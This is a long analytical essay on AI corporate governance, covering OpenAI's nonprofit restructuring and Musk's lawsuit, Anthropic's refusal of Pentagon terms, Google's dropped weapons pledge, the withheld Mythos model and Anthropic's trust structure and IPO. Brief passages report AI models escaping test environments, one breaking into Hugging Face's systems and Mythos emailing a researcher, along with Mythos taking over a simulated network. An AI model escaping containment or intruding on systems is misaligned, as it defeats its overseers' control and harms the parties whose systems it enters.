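After Musk's trial, Ebrahim said in Tufts Now's *Elon Musk Lost, but Did the Public Interest Lose Too?* that the foundation had given up nearly three-quarters of its "ownership". That is closer to the truth, but he still assumes that the nonprofit used to own everything, when investors and employees already held most of the economic value.

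Ebrahim thought the attorneys general should have demanded more. By his account, when the California health insurer Health Net converted in 1992, regulators made it transfer 80% of its equity to a nonprofit foundation, giving the foundation majority control. The comparison is useful for questioning the size of the stake OpenAI's foundation received, but it is less convincing as a model. Ebrahim does not say how much outside investors had put into Health Net, while Microsoft alone had put $13.8 billion into OpenAI and had a contractual claim on its profits. An 80% stake for OpenAI's foundation would have left Microsoft, SoftBank, the staff and others to share 20%. Still, Ebrahim is right to ask how the parties arrived at the foundation's 26% stake, which neither attorney general's published terms explain.

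The answer depends partly on whether the foundation kept real control. If it did, nobody owed it the 20% to 40% that Horwitz and her co-authors mentioned. If its control is only nominal, it gave up control worth $100 billion to $200 billion at OpenAI's valuation of about $500 billion, and got nothing specific in return.

Ebrahim's better objection is that the two boards overlap. When he wrote, every director of the foundation except Kolter also sat on the board of OpenAI Group, and he found it "hard to see how they might oversee themselves". OpenAI says it wanted to avoid "fragmented governance". Page Hedley, a former employee who helped organise the open letters, also argued in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* that the power to dismiss the company's directors means much less if the people who hold it would be dismissing themselves. In 2023 the difficulty was that three of the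 six directors worked for OpenAI. Now Altman is the only employee on the foundation's board, but most of the other directors owe duties to the company as well as to the charity.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen went further. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence of it "ever imposing its values on the for-profit". That overlooks November 2023, when the nonprofit's directors did so, though their decision lasted only five days. Newer evidence comes from Musk's trial, where Kolter testified that his committee had formally requested delays to models twice and that its requests for more data had held up others. He said nobody at the company pushed back. He did not explain in public what the problems were, so it is unclear whether these were serious disputes or short postponements that suited everyone.

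Events in 2026 have cast doubt on the new arrangement. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told Kolter's committee about similar earlier failures. The committee's members work part-time, and the campaigners found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His testimony lends some support to Ebrahim, since the 2025 conditions gave the foundation's committee the final say.

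The foundation's board has also grown. David Vélez and Robin Vince, businessmen who run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, joined the boards of both the foundation and the company in July 2026. In September the foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on testing AI models for the US government. He also sits on the safety committee but is only an observer on the company's board.

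Delaware required at least two foundation-only directors by late October 2026, and Christiano is the second. California's memorandum instead requires "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which, read literally, means someone who was already a director in October 2025. In practice, a newcomer with Christiano's background may well be more independent than a sitting director who gives up one of two seats, but two foundation-only directors are still a small part of the whole board.

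### Musk's defeat and the limits of private lawsuits

Elon Musk went to court to undo the conversion. He sued OpenAI in February 2024, withdrew the case and filed it again, later adding Microsoft as a defendant. He wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. On 18 May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland, California, took less than two hours to find against him.

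Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, explained the next day how little the jury had decided. Ian Murray teaches law at the University of Western Australia, and Alexandra Andhov holds a chair in law and technology at the University of Auckland. The jury found only that Musk had waited too long to bring his main claims, which were breach of a founding contract and breach of charitable trust. It did not consider whether OpenAI had strayed from its mission, or whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves at a charity's expense. The verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) reproduced, bears this out: the jurors answered only questions about the time limit and never got to the allegations themselves. (Murray and Andhov wrote that the jury dismissed the lawsuit. Strictly, its verdict was advisory, and the judge accepted it and dismissed the case.)

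They concluded that the case shows how difficult it is to rely on private individuals to enforce the rules for nonprofits. They had little space to explain why, but their own history of OpenAI points to one reason. The company created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, released its GPT-2 model only in stages that year, and in 2020 sold access to GPT-3 while keeping its workings secret. Mission drift is gradual by definition, so a donor who sues at the first step has little harm to show, while one who waits until the change is obvious may miss the deadline for suing.

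Another difficulty is that a plaintiff's motives can become the focus of the trial and damage a good case. Few people can afford to sue a company of OpenAI's size, and those who can are likely to have interests of their own. Musk founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023, and OpenAI argued that he had supported earlier plans for a for-profit business and was now trying to hurt a rival. Ebrahim thought the issue Musk raised had merit, "even if Musk is not an ideal messenger".

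In Delaware this work falls mainly to the attorney general, not to private individuals. The attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Horwitz and her co-authors had noted in 2024 that an attorney general or a court could authorise another charity to sue, and that the federal tax authority could also step in. But the two attorneys general have now agreed not to object to the reorganisation. Bonta made his agreement conditional on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him, and disputes over the memorandum would go to a court in San Francisco. However, the only parties to the memorandum are his office and OpenAI, so if OpenAI breaks its promises, the public will mostly have to depend on an elected official to act. It would therefore be useful for the attorneys general to publish their reasoning, as Ebrahim has requested.

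Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. There is no public sign of a ruling yet. Murray and Andhov expected the appeal to depend on a narrow legal question, such as when a reasonable person should have realised that OpenAI had changed. If so, a win for Musk would not by itself settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

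They described OpenAI as "a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder" and expected it to list its shares at the end of 2026, at a valuation of up to $1 trillion. The description is a little unfair, because the foundation can appoint the whole board and stop a release. The date now looks too early. OpenAI announced in June that it had filed confidential paperwork for a listing (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*), but The Decoder later cited a New York Times report that the company was leaning towards 2027.

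A listing would add many more shareholders who want a return, and would test the special rights that the foundation holds through its Class N shares. OpenAI Group cannot take away those rights without the foundation's written consent. But the memorandum lets the foundation's board decide whether to give up the shares, and nearly all of that board's members are also directors of OpenAI Group.

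## Anthropic, Google and the limits that companies set themselves

Most of the academics who wrote about OpenAI wanted governments to restrain it. In early 2026, however, the US government demanded that Anthropic remove two limits on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which attack without human oversight.

### The Pentagon's demand

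Emmanuelle Vaast, a professor of information systems at McGill University, wrote about Anthropic's refusal in The Conversation's *From Anthropic to Iran* (2026). The article appeared on 3 March, days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. According to McGill University's *AI red lines* (2026), she explained that advanced models can increasingly analyse intelligence, rank targets and recommend strategic actions.

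Anthropic's limits had been in its usage policy since June 2024, before the Pentagon signed a deal with the company worth up to $200 million in July 2025, as The New Republic's *Who’s Deciding Where the Bombs Drop in Iran?* reports. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Amodei refused on 26 February. These dates come from a later court opinion, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises.

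Hegseth then declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon bar a supplier's products from the Pentagon's systems and from the work contractors do for it. He made the formal decision on the day Vaast's article came out. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

In a statement quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, Amodei gave two reasons for the exceptions: AI can undermine democratic values in a few cases, and some uses are beyond what current technology can do "safely and reliably". The first reason applies mostly to surveillance and the second mostly to weapons, so better technology could in principle remove only the second. Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence work and said that neither use had ever been part of Anthropic's contracts with the department.

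The Pentagon argues that the government, rather than Anthropic, should decide how the military uses Claude. Congress and the courts determine what the military may lawfully do, and voters can replace the government but not Anthropic's leaders. The New Republic, which is hostile to the Pentagon's position, summarises it as the view that whoever buys a tool sets the terms of its use. Another worry is that an AI company can retrain its model after delivery, whereas a missile's maker cannot change how it behaves. A commander who relies on Claude needs to know that it will not refuse a lawful task because someone at Anthropic disapproves.

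This is a serious argument, and a federal appeals court in Washington largely accepted the practical part of it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude doing work the department considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

But "any lawful use" protects people only as well as the law does, and lawmakers wrote most surveillance law before a machine could read everyone's messages. The argument about elections also holds only if the government respects legal limits. Another Conversation article, *The Pentagon Strong-Armed AI Firms Before Iran Strikes* (2026), warned that questions about ethical AI may be abandoned when democratic norms are collapsing. That is a reason to distrust the Pentagon's assurances, but a weaker reason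 to trust Anthropic's, since a company can rewrite its usage policy whenever it likes.

The supply chain risk label is harder to defend than the demand. If the Pentagon could not accept Anthropic's terms, it could have dropped the contract and bought another company's model. But it also restricted what its contractors could use. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that in August 2026 a federal judge in Northern California found that one of the government's two designations was "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security.

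On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, made under a 2018 procurement law, by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

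### Project Maven and Google's pledge

Vaast compared Anthropic's refusal with Google's experience of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. After an outcry over the contract in 2018, Google did not renew it and published AI principles. Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, according to Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons*. The principles also ruled out certain kinds of surveillance.

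Google deleted these commitments on 4 February 2025. EPIC, a US privacy group, argued in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that the new principles were vague enough to permit military weapons and surveillance.

Zena Assaad, who lectures in engineering at the Australian National University, responded within a week in The Conversation's *Google Has Dropped Its Promise Not to Use AI for Weapons* (2025). She called the change part of a "troubling trend", citing Meta and OpenAI, which had also recently opened their technology to more military uses. She linked the trend to US national security policy and the rivalry with China. This is more convincing than an explanation about Google alone, such as a change of mind among its managers, because several companies changing their policies in a short time suggests that they were responding to the same customer.

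When reporters asked about the deletion, a Google spokesperson sent them a blog post. It said that "democracies should lead in AI development", guided by values such as freedom and equality (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). This is a reasonable argument for some military work, because a democracy whose best engineers refuse to help it may end up worse defended than a dictatorship whose engineers have no choice. But it does not explain why Google had to remove the whole passage when it could have kept a narrower promise of the kind Anthropic later defended.

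Anthropic's refusal a year later was an exception to the trend Assaad described, though it also showed that a company could suffer for refusing. Anthropic's limits still allowed much military use of Claude. US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Maven, which the company Palantir now oversees, ran on Claude and generated hundreds of targets with precise coordinates and an order of priority. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, cites this Washington Post reporting in Tech Policy Press.

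The programme continued after Google left in 2018, and eventually used a model from Anthropic, the company best known for refusing the Pentagon. This did not obviously break Anthropic's rules, which excluded weapons that act without human oversight but not software that suggests bombing targets to a human. That distinction matters less if the human has hundreds of suggestions to approve and very little time for each.

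Vaast found the existing safeguards inadequate. Her *Anthropic–Pentagon Dispute* (2026), an Indian reprint of her article, also raises the harder question of who sets the limits on AI in wartime, which nobody has answered. The two cases rule out some candidates. Google dropped its own limits when its view of the world changed, and the Pentagon had an obvious interest in having no limits beyond the law. If Congress wrote Anthropic's two exceptions into law, they would bind every supplier, and the Pentagon could no longer object that a private company was overruling an elected government. Someone would still have to check how the military used the models in secret, which neither a law nor a contract clause can do.

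### The decision to withhold Mythos

Anthropic set itself a different kind of limit on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not immediately release the model to the public. The company considered Mythos too good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It instead gave selected organisations access through a scheme called Project Glasswing, so they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools.

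A week later, Karanasios and Akhlaghpour (2026), two information systems researchers at the University of Queensland, wrote about the decision for The Conversation in *Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing*. They thought people should take the announcement seriously but be careful about Anthropic's claims. The company said Mythos had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one in the security-focused system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Mythos had also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, in a way that could give an attacker complete control of a machine.

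Outsiders could not check most of this, which was a problem for the two researchers. Anthropic said more than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still secret because nobody had patched them yet. Keeping them secret is responsible, as the researchers acknowledged, but the public had to take the company's word. The researchers also mentioned early reports that Mythos had followed instructions to get out of a closed test environment and email a researcher. Anthropic itself assessed the risk of harmful autonomous behaviour as very low, and saw more danger in people directing the model to do harm.

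They pointed out that OpenAI had held back its GPT-2 model in 2019, when Amodei was a leading researcher there, and that GPT-2 now looks primitive. This is the best evidence for treating such announcements as marketing. A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also calling it very powerful, and it risks little by doing so if nobody can test the claim.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, was able to test Mythos, however, and found that it took over a simulated corporate network in three out of ten attempts. No earlier model had done so. Ahmad (2026), a cybersecurity researcher who teaches management information systems at West Virginia University, reported this in a second Conversation article, which West Virginia University (2026) publicised on 5 May. He also wrote that Mythos had found 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, and that engineers with little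 security experience had used it to complete attacks overnight that might take an expert weeks.

Ahmad accepted these results but denied that Mythos was a radical departure. Most of the flaws it found were of well-known types, and it found them by the usual steps of scanning code, looking for patterns and testing whether an attack works. The flaws had remained because defenders lack the resources to look for everything or fix everything they find. He thought Mythos showed how fragile existing systems already were.

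Ahmad is probably right about the types of flaw, but this is not much comfort. Picking locks is an ordinary way to burgle a house, but a town would still have a new problem if anyone could suddenly pick any lock. Ahmad partly concedes this when he writes that the researchers were worried about scale and speed, and that the most important question is whether attackers or defenders will benefit first.

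His point about repairs strengthens the case for withholding the model. If defenders were already slow to fix the flaws they knew about, a tool that finds thousands more will leave them further behind, and the 99% figure suggests this was happening. Releasing Mythos at once would have let attackers look for the same flaws while most were still open. Anthropic had argued much the same, saying that the improvements that make the model better at patching also make it better at attacking, so defenders needed a head start.

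The decision therefore looks like a real precaution that was also good publicity. Anthropic gave up some sales, which makes the decision a costly signal of the kind Helen Toner and her co-authors described in 2023, using an earlier Anthropic delay as their example. But it gave up less than it appears, since the companies that did get access included some of the largest possible customers.

The decision also belongs in the argument about corporate power because of those companies. Karanasios and Akhlaghpour list Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Apple, Cisco, Nvidia and JPMorganChase among the participants, along with open-source organisations such as the Linux Foundation. Amazon and Google are also major investors in Anthropic. Karanasios and Akhlaghpour end by asking who gets access to powerful models, who oversees their use and who decides which are the "right hands".

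Anthropic decided who could take part in Glasswing. It had a sensible reason to choose the companies that maintain widely used software, since they are the ones that can repair it, and hospitals and water utilities that install the updates benefit too. Yet an arrangement like this gives the biggest companies a security tool that their smaller competitors cannot buy. In 2023, Peter Bloom proposed public investment to reduce this sort of dependence. Having a public body choose the participants would be a more modest step, and that body would at least have to explain why it left others out.

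### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the stock market

Whether Anthropic keeps its limits depends on who controls it. It is a public benefit corporation, like OpenAI Group, and it also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company. The trustees can appoint and remove some of the directors, and Anthropic designed the trust so that they would eventually choose a majority of the board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that they have this power through a special class of shares.

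According to Kingston, a business ethics professor, the Trust's appointees became a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, when the Trust added Vas Narasimhan. By then Anthropic had already refused the Pentagon, and a week earlier it had announced that it was withholding Mythos. Neither decision can show what a board with a Trust majority will do, and Amodei and the earlier board are mainly responsible for both.

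Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at an offer price of $83. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, plus $26 billion from a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The press estimated the company's value at about $1.5 trillion. The Conversation's article on the listing warned Australians thinking of buying shares that there was a catch for small investors. Burns (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, linked to the article the day before trading began. Academics discussed control of the company mainly in interviews with news organisations.

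New shareholders will have little influence. Vonk (2026) read the prospectus for *Anthropic goes public*, found five classes of share and concluded that investors "pay but don't decide". Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, quotes Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, as saying in The Verge that the Trust and the founders together hold the real power, so the public has to trust them to balance society's interests properly. He also writes that the founders have kept majority control over the board, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that the Trust appointed most of the directors. Whether the founders or the Trust control the board, the arrangement shields the company from impatient shareholders but gives the public weaker protection against the company.

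The Trust may also be less permanent than it looks. A Harvard law paper, which Fortune (2026) reported in June, found that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the arrangement. It still rated Anthropic's model above OpenAI's. Investors cannot abolish the OpenAI Foundation's special shares, but most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board they are supposed to supervise. Anthropic's trustees are financially independent but may be easier to remove. If investors kept their power after the listing, the main threat to the Trust would come from holders of the shares with more votes, since ordinary buyers have so little say.

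Being a public benefit corporation gives a company's directors some legal protection. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated this with Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to run a public forum, rejecting his offer would have breached their duties to shareholders, because he was offering far more than their advisers said the company was worth. Gadinis said a public benefit charter is meant to keep directors out of that position. But such a charter more clearly allows directors to put the public first than requires them to, and the experts Ortutay consulted said that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society.

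As he opened trading, Amodei told the doubters that an obsession with safety and public benefit had been in Anthropic's "DNA from the start". Ortutay reports that the founders have also promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and that the company will put at least 5% of its shares into a fund for the public's benefit. These are large commitments, but they concern what happens to the money after Anthropic has made it, and would not stop the company from releasing a dangerous model to make more.

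Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told Ortutay that the real test will come when public benefit is costly. Anthropic can reasonably say it has already faced one such test, with the Pentagon. But that contract was worth at most $200 million, about a quarter of 1% of what the company raised in November, although losing military contractors as customers could cost it much more. Anthropic is now burning through billions of dollars and will have to ask its shareholders for patience for years, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). Holding back its best model would cost far more in those years than it did in April.
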